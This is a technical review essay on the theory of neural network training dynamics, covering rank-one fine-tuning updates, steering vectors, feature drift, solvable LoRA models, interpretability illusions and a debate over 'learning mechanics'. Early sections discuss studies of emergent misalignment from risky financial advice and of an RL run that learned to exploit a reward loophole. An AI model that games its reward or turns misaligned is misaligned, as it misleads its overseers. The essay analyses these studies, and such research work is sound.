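*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also describes a phase change during training, when the model learns the directions it needs for misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this change in Qwen2.5-14B during the training of a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice. Following the earlier work, they took the adapter's vector five steps before and five steps after each checkpoint, subtracted the current vector from both, and calculated the cosine between the two differences. This cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction. It spiked at about step 200.

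The spike suggests a turn, but noise could also produce a spike. Suppose five steps move the vector by a steady amount μ in a fixed direction, plus a random displacement of size s. In a high-dimensional space, the cosine is about −μ²/(μ² + s²). It rises from −0.9 to −0.5 if μ falls from 3s to s, even though the steady motion never changes direction. Rao and colleagues left out very small vectors to limit noise, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Comparing b itself well before and well after step 200 would show more directly how far it rotates.

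The spike also didn't track behaviour reliably. Rao and colleagues trained the model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and saw no similar spike in the later phases. When the safe and risky answers were matched in length, the model could become misaligned again. Earlier, when the safe answers were much longer, 40 safe examples had seemed enough to realign the model and protect it from the second round of risky training. These results come from one base model and eight evaluation questions, with 50 answers to each.

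Even if the direction v stays fixed, steady growth of c along it could change behaviour abruptly enough to look like a phase change. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), a small change in the model's output scores affects its behaviour in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an aligned answer. The same factor applies to the probability of a misaligned answer. If training raises the log-odds of misalignment steadily from −6 to −3, its probability rises only from 0.2 to 4.7 per cent, but a further rise from −3 to 0 takes it to 50 per cent.

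### Rank-one updates in reinforcement learning

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether unrestricted training also produces a rank-one change, which can't be determined from training a rank-one adapter. They split the total change in each weight matrix into singular components, like the modes of a linear network. They kept only the strongest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, enlarged it to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. For reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Many more components were needed for supervised fine-tuning or distillation, which train on given answers.

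The 99 per cent figure is a ratio of accuracies, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent. Before training, the model would already score 75 per cent on this measure. A rank-one model with 79.2 per cent accuracy would score 99 per cent but recover 96 per cent of the gain. Each weight matrix also has its own leading direction, so the result doesn't reduce the whole network to a single direction.

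Cai and colleagues also report that the leading component changes almost linearly during training, which would make its direction predictable rather than constant. Their measure of linearity relates u₁ to accuracy across checkpoints, and a vector with thousands of coordinates can easily fit a short accuracy curve. Their extrapolation from early checkpoints is better evidence, since it kept over 96 per cent of the final performance while speeding up training by up to 2.5 times.

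Direct comparisons show that the leading direction of the update, u₁, turns somewhat even in well-behaved runs. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared u₁ at steps 20 and 80 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found a mean cosine of about 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. In a run that learned to exploit a loophole in the reward, the mean was about 0.2 lower, and some layers fell below 0.1. Some similarity is expected because both updates include the first 20 steps. In a random walk, the complete updates would have a cosine of √(20/80) = 0.5, but the baseline for their leading directions would need a separate calculation.

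Deng and colleagues then restricted the gradient to directions from a short period of clean supervised training. After two passes through the data, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with zero for ordinary reinforcement learning. They didn't test the same number of random directions for comparison, so part of the benefit could come from restricting learning in general.

### One vector and the word "To"

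Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which c is the same for every input. They froze a model and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream at one layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It, vectors at most layers improved performance on mathematics. No single vector matched a set of vectors at all layers. According to *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), such a set can recover the performance of full reinforcement learning.

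The last-layer vector in the Qwen model gave more than half the gain of full training. It worked mostly by making the model start its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. So a direction can raise reasoning scores without representing reasoning.

As in the misalignment experiments, different directions ended up having similar effects. The changes caused by a vector at an early layer were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. But by the end of the network, the average changes caused by vectors at all layers except the last had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75.

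These directions transferred only partly between models. Vectors trained at all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the gain that the version's own vectors gave, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. Moving further along a useful direction can also do harm. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model trained with the help of such a vector loses its gain if the vector is added again during use.

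### Old features after reinforcement learning

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether features keep their directions after fine-tuning by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. At each layer of each model, Nabi computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on 200 factual questions from the average on 200 mathematics problems. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 across layers, and it averaged 0.445 for directions found by a trained linear classifier. Similarity was lowest around layer 15 of 28 and partly recovered in later layers. Each model's own direction still separated the mathematics problems from the factual questions almost perfectly.

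Nabi does not estimate sampling error by repeating the measurement with new prompts, but a rough calculation suggests that it is not the main cause. With 200 prompts per group, the error in the difference of averages has a mean squared length of S²/100, where S² is the total variance within a group. For two independent samples to give a cosine of 0.45, S would have to be about 11 times the distance between the groups. If the variance were spread evenly over the 1,024 dimensions, a threshold along the true direction would classify only about 93 per cent of prompts correctly, whereas the measured directions exceeded 99 per cent at the best layers. Using the same prompts for both models further reduces the effect of sampling error.

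The measured direction also depends on the method used to find it. Even within the original model, the difference of averages and the classifier's direction had a mean cosine of 0.85, and only about 0.73 near layer 15. When two groups are easy to separate, many directions can separate them. These groups were especially easy, since a classifier given only which words a prompt contained was 96 per cent accurate. Nabi also did not train the GRPO version and had no control model, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning.

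Even a real rotation of this kind is compatible with a fixed v. If d is the original difference between the groups, the one-direction formula gives

d′ = d + (c₁ − c₂)v,

where c₁ and c₂ are the groups' average shifts. If v is perpendicular to d and c₁ − c₂ is twice the length of d, the cosine between d and d′ is 1/√5, or 0.447. Nabi's result is therefore evidence against assuming that old features stay in place, but not against a one-direction change. Testing the latter would require the differences h′(x) − h(x) for individual prompts, and a count of how many directions they span.

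In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found smaller changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and kept the same dictionary for all 13 checkpoints of a 600-step GRPO run. They compared the features active at the start with those active at later checkpoints, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. This overlap fell gradually from 1 to 0.716 by the end of the run.

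Du and colleagues describe an overlap of 0.716 between the two sets of active features as 28 per cent turnover. If the sets are equally large, though, that overlap means about one active feature in six was replaced. The directions in the dictionary are fixed, so the method can show which features become active but can't directly show a feature rotating. The dictionary also left about half the variance of the activations unexplained, and part of a rotation could be in that half.

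The features that grew most mainly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding their directions to the original model amounts to adding one fixed vector. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5 to 19 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5 to 33 per cent. Another set of features was needed for arithmetic, since removing it lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 36 to 24 per cent. But activating this set in the original model recovered only 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added. The trained model kept these features active while it wrote its answer, but they faded in the original model. A fixed vector seems to capture a change of format better than a change in computation.

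### A solvable model of a rank-one adapter

The overlap equations for a single target direction can show how a rank-one adapter finds its direction. In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026), the target is σ(β·x), and the fine-tuned model is

f(x) = σ((μβ + uw)·x).

Pretraining supplies μβ, where μ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the target the model has already learned. The adapter has a trainable strength u and unit direction w, both of which change during fine-tuning. If the inputs are Gaussian and new at each step, the expected loss depends on only two changing numbers, u and the overlap m = w·β.

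The linear case σ(z) = z shows how this works. Half the expected squared error is

L = ½[(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)um + u²],

so gradient flow, with w kept at length 1, gives

du/dt = (1 − μ)m − u,  dm/dt = (1 − μ)u(1 − m²).

With d inputs, u and m start at about 1/√d. While they are small, both grow at the rate

λ = ½(−1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²)),

and they become substantial after a time of about ln(d)/2λ. The table gives the results for 1,000 inputs.

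| Pretraining μ | Initial squared error | Growth rate λ | Time to find the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 350 |

A model with more pretraining starts fine-tuning with a lower error but improves more slowly, because the remaining error provides only a weak signal. By about t = 8, the model with no pretraining has an error below 0.01 and has overtaken the one with μ = 0.9. The change to the weights has rank one throughout, but the adapter's direction w starts almost perpendicular to β and turns by nearly 90 degrees.

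For the sigmoid and erf functions, more pretraining also slows the search, while for ReLU a little pretraining speeds it up slightly. Some functions have a value of μ at which the first-order signal vanishes and the search stalls. For σ(z) = z³ − 3z, this value is μ ≈ 0.32, calculated from the gradient of the expected loss. Training on squared labels during the search prevents the stall.

Nwemadji and colleagues tested the main prediction on small vision transformers. They pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned with LoRA on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Between the earliest and latest pretraining checkpoints, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.1 to 76.0 per cent, but accuracy on SVHN after 100 epochs of fine-tuning fell from 40.3 to 35.6 per cent. When they pretrained on letters and fine-tuned on pictures of clothing, an intermediate checkpoint did best. These results agree with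 the theory, but final accuracies don't show that a slow search for a direction caused them. The theory doesn't yet cover attention layers.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

Fine-tuning can also remove a behaviour while the representations behind it stay intact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into a pair of simpler symbols by one of several interchangeable rules, and this repeats over four levels until only tokens remain. They pretrained transformers on the full grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half the rules.

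The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. To test whether the models still encoded their meaning, Luo and colleagues replaced a retained rule in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the final hidden representations. The representations stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude longer than the models kept producing the deleted rules, and the models could still use deleted rules in the context to predict the next token.

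The calculation for the fast phase treats the output as a linear readout of fixed features. The first gradient step is proportional to the difference between the old and new probabilities of the next token. When few of the rules remain, this difference shrinks as k^(−ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level in the grammar. The time to suppress a rule should therefore grow as k^(ℓ/2), so with k = 3 the fourth level should take about five times as long as the first. The measured times matched this prediction, although the argument is fully justified only for the lowest level. All the weights were trainable, so the change may have occurred outside the output layer even though the readout model predicted the times.

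Noise drives the slow phase, in which representations are lost. The Adam optimiser makes every update roughly as large as the learning rate η. In t steps, a weight moves about ηt if its updates keep the same sign, but only about η√t if their signs are random. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. Reducing the learning rate tenfold should make suppression 10 times slower and the loss of representations 100 times slower. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates and found that the suppression curves coincided with time rescaled by η, and the representation curves with time rescaled by η².

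Another test changed the loss so that tokens the model had already made very unlikely no longer contributed to it. Suppression then stopped at a low level, but the representations drifted as before, so the drift doesn't come from continued pressure against the deleted rules. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the drift and could even preserve the representations. Since the drift comes from random updates rather than a consistent gradient, there is no reason to expect it to follow one fixed direction.

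The same separation appeared in an eight-layer model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. Until then, renewed training on French restored its French immediately, but afterwards relearning was much harder. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use one style of code formatting, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

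## What agreement between a reduced model and a network establishes

A reduced model can match a network's loss curve even if the network learns in some other way. The match supports the model's mechanism only to the extent that other plausible mechanisms would have failed the same test. A fitted curve is therefore the weakest evidence. A prediction made without refitting is stronger, a predicted scaling law is usually stronger still, and an intervention on the variable specified in the model is the strongest.

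### From a fitted curve to an intervention

In a two-layer linear network, the strength of each mode follows a logistic curve. Suppose another network learns a skill as thousands of small parts, each in a sudden jump, and the times of the jumps are normally distributed. Its progress follows a cumulative normal curve. With the best-fitting midpoint and width, the two curves never differ by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a good fit doesn't show which mechanism produced the curve. The second mechanism is plausible. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher's response to the paper by Simon and colleagues, describes the view that the smooth loss curves of large models are made up of many small, abrupt gains.

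The linear theory is easier to refute once its constants are fixed. If two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the theory predicts that the weaker mode takes 2.6 times as long to reach its halfway point, whatever the learning rate. The account with many jumps implies no such ratio. But an incomplete model can also pass such a test. On sparse parity, plain mean-field theory predicted roughly where learning begins, although it did not explain how neurons select their inputs.

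A scaling law tests how a result changes over a wide range, and the test doesn't depend on unknown constants. For example, making a mode's initial strength a thousand times smaller adds a fixed amount to the delay in a two-layer linear network, but multiplies the delay in a three-layer one. Changing the learning rate can't turn one pattern into the other. The best-known scaling laws concern large models, whose test loss falls as a power of the compute, the amount of data and the number of weights. Simon and colleagues call predicting these exponents in advance "a decisive test" of any theory that claims to explain them, and say that no current theory can predict them robustly in realistic settings. *thoughts on learning mechanics* says such a prediction is valuable because the exponent is a single number that reflects the data, the architecture and the training algorithm.

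For the same reason, though, an exponent gives little information about any one of them. In the scaling estimates of Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, a network with two hidden layers needs data in proportion to its input dimension whether its first layer learns the target direction or stays random. Predicting the distribution of neurons' weights can therefore be stronger evidence for a claim about features than predicting the right exponent.

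Interventions test whether a network uses a variable from the reduced model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to report two independent properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. For each property, they computed the difference between the expected hidden vectors with and without it. Moving the hidden vectors far enough along this difference flipped the network's answer about that property for every input. Its answers about the other property stayed the same, except after extremely large moves.

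This experiment shows that the trained network uses the two directions, but not how it learned them. Testing a claim about learning requires an intervention during training, such as clamping part of an induction circuit or removing a mode from every gradient. Even a successful intervention may show only that a variable is sufficient. The induction head still formed when training could change only three numbers, but a less restricted network might form one in another way. Similarly, in the experiments on emergent misalignment, two barely related directions at the same layer each made a model misaligned.

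### The same outputs from different representations

Most of these tests compare outputs, which don't determine the hidden representation. Suppose a linear network represents two inputs by the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the second hidden coordinate by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on that coordinate by ten leaves every output unchanged. But the hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the cosine between them falls from 0.71 to 0.10. A theory that correctly predicts every output therefore fits both networks equally well, although the first represents the two inputs as similar and the second represents them as almost unrelated.

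Any invertible linear change to the hidden layer leaves the network's output the same if the next layer undoes it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every two-layer linear network that reaches the lowest possible training error on a given dataset. Without a further condition, the hidden layer can take almost any form. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they found optimal weights that make the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant.

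Requiring small weights removes most of this freedom. The optimal networks with the smallest |W₁|² + |W₂|² all have the same similarities between inputs. For whitened inputs, aligned training from small weights produces these same similarities.

If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs the inputs, the expected loss rises by ½σ²|W₂W₁|². This increase and the error on new data both depend only on the product of the layers, so neither robustness to input noise nor low error on new data can favour one hidden representation over another. If noise disturbs the weights instead, and is suitably scaled in each layer, the expected loss contains a term proportional to |W₁X|² + |W₂|², where the columns of X are the training inputs. In the example above, suppose the second hidden coordinate has an output weight of 1. Stretching that coordinate by a factor c changes its share of this penalty from 2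 to c² + 1/c², which is about 100 for c = 10. Robustness to weight noise therefore fixes the similarities.

Braun and colleagues show that weight noise and small weights favour the same similarities when the inputs are whitened. Otherwise, weight noise favours similarities that reflect only the targets, while small weights also preserve some of the structure of the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and have representations that the task fully determines, yet differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

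This freedom also makes it risky to conclude that networks with similar representations compute the same function. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. How well this worked depended more on what constrained each representation than on whether the networks computed the same function. When they let the weights drift among solutions to a single task, a linear decoder fitted to the original hidden layer soon failed, even though task performance did not change.

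The hidden activations of a ReLU network can also change while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, then changed its weights until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. They also tried changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons with zero output weight. As in the linear theory, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise disturbed the weights, but not when it disturbed the inputs. These experiments cover only a few kinds of change, because nobody has a complete description of the solutions for general nonlinear networks.

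The results of Braun and colleagues hold however a network reaches its solution. A theory of training can support more specific conclusions because it also uses the starting weights. For instance, in the linear theory of Dominé and colleagues, the initial imbalance between the layers determines which of them takes on the structure of the task. But using such a result to infer the hidden representation from the outputs relies on an assumption about the starting weights, and the direct way to check the inference is to measure the hidden layer.

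### Simplified models on new inputs

A description can also be accurate for a network's usual inputs and wrong for others. For example, a linear student has weights w = β + δ and 100 Gaussian inputs of variance 1, where β has length 1 and δ is perpendicular to it with length 0.1. The average squared error is 0.01, or 1 per cent of the target's variance. But for an input of typical length, 10, that points along δ, the target is 0 and the student's output is 1. The overlap equations give the correct average error but can't identify this input, because the direction of δ is not one of their variables.

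*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports failures of this kind in trained transformers. The two-layer models learned to complete strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The second attention layer attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer by keeping only the directions in which its queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

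The original also did poorly on strings nested more deeply than those in training, getting about 75 per cent of them right. A version with eight directions seemed to explain the original's errors, because at shallow depths it attended to much the same wrong brackets. But at depths 11 and 12 it did poorly on some brackets that the original handled correctly.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overstating how well the original model generalises. Friedman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a rule that gives all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except at greater depths, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the original often gave the correct bracket the most attention but also attended to others.

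Four-layer models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, especially for words that had already appeared in the same function. One head, which behaved like an induction head, mattered most for these words. Simplifying this head left the model with 75 per cent of its correct predictions in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. Java code with deeper nesting showed no gap, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

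There are two plausible causes. The training strings may lack the variation that matters on new data, and fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs should then help. Or the variation may be present but too small to rank among the leading directions. Lampinen and colleagues later showed that the second cause is possible. Their network computed both an easy and a hard property perfectly on held-out inputs, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When they kept only the two leading principal components, the network still computed the easy property perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Removing the leading components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy property.

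The imbalance came partly from the order of learning, since training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, because a network can represent a complicated property in several ways. They found biases in the opposite direction in some image tasks, so small variance isn't a reliable sign of a difficult feature. Their experiment supports an explanation of Friedman and colleagues' result but doesn't test that explanation directly, because the network was of a different kind and wasn't given unfamiliar inputs.

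Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want guarantees about when detail can be safely discarded. They propose to adapt renormalisation, a method from physics that removes fine detail step by step and tracks which of its effects survive at larger scales. By this criterion, a direction is unimportant if its influence shrinks as the description becomes coarser, regardless of its variance. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet provide a bound that would have let researchers anticipate the failures in the bracket models.

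### Coarse laws, solvable models and features

Researchers disagree about how much this kind of theory can eventually explain. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued for "learning mechanics", a theory that predicts coarse statistics of training from the equations that govern it. One of their examples is the edge of stability. When a network trains on its full dataset at every step with learning rate η, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so once λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In a real network, the resulting oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, which keeps the largest curvature near 2/η. This pattern holds for several architectures and has a quantitative explanation, but we can't infer from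 it what any of the networks represents.

Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They expect the detailed study of features and circuits to remain a separate field, related to learning mechanics as biology is to physics. They reply to the objection that decades of attempts at a theory have failed by arguing that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given theorists far more to measure. They also argue that a theory can be useful long before it explains a whole language model, and their main example is the transfer of learning rates between models of different widths under μP.

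Nam and colleagues argued in 2025 that theorists should first solve layerwise linear models, in which the output is linear in the weights of each layer separately. Simon and colleagues cite them to support the point that deep linear networks retain many hallmarks of deep learning, including saddles, sharp transitions and a strong dependence on the initial weights. When a linear network reproduces such an effect, the effect doesn't require an activation function. But a linear network can't represent the nonlinear features that make deep learning useful, and Simon and colleagues list solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning as an open problem.

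Vaintrob and Greenspan instead argue that interpreting a mechanism in a real network always means matching it to an idealised model that people already understand, so interpretability researchers need a large stock of reduced models. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, rely on an idealisation from compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics. Vaintrob and Greenspan's main example of success is modular addition. They say a mean-field analysis would have revealed the trigonometric mechanism even if nobody had found it by studying trained networks. But they overstate how precisely experiments have confirmed this theory, because the close match with measured neurons comes from the task with a cubic target, not from modular addition.

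LawrenceC, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, made the sharpest criticism in *Quick Paper Review* in late April 2026. According to the review, learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena researchers already knew about, and language-model engineers have not found it useful. LawrenceC also argues that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", so it can't be used to audit one. The review makes an exception for μP but adds that experiments or simple toy models could have produced the same rules.

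The charge of explaining only known results is fair for large language models but too broad for small networks. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, for example, predicted the noise level at which neurons specialise without fitting a constant to their experiments. The remark about μP is also a weaker objection to reduced models than to elaborate mathematics. In the comments, LawrenceC says that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to sparse autoencoders that at least one leading AI company uses. Vaintrob and Greenspan make a similar case for a stock of idealised models.

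One commenter argued that if sophisticated theories of learning still can't explain language models, much of the relevant complexity is probably in the data. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory can derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks. LawrenceC replied that the learner matters too, since a rock can't generalise from any data, and doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary.

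A few days later, LawrenceC partly changed position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, in part because of Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni. In a comment on another post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC credited Vaintrob's arguments for mean-field theory. One argument in that discussion was that corrections to the lazy limit leave most of its poor generalisation in place, whereas other limits behave better. LawrenceC had thought of μP as one person's achievement, but now traced it to earlier mean-field work on how signals pass through random networks. The field therefore had at least one tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions.

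The revised post still says that a theory of "what particular features get learned" is far from established. Simon and colleagues propose predicting the exponents of scaling laws as a test, but passing it would not establish such a theory, because networks with different features can have the same exponent. Theorists know in advance which features to look for in solvable tasks, but not in text and images. Simon and colleagues list both a formal definition of a feature and a theory of natural data among their open problems. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, which is otherwise enthusiastic about their programme, calls targets that depend on a single direction the closest thing so far to a theory of data.
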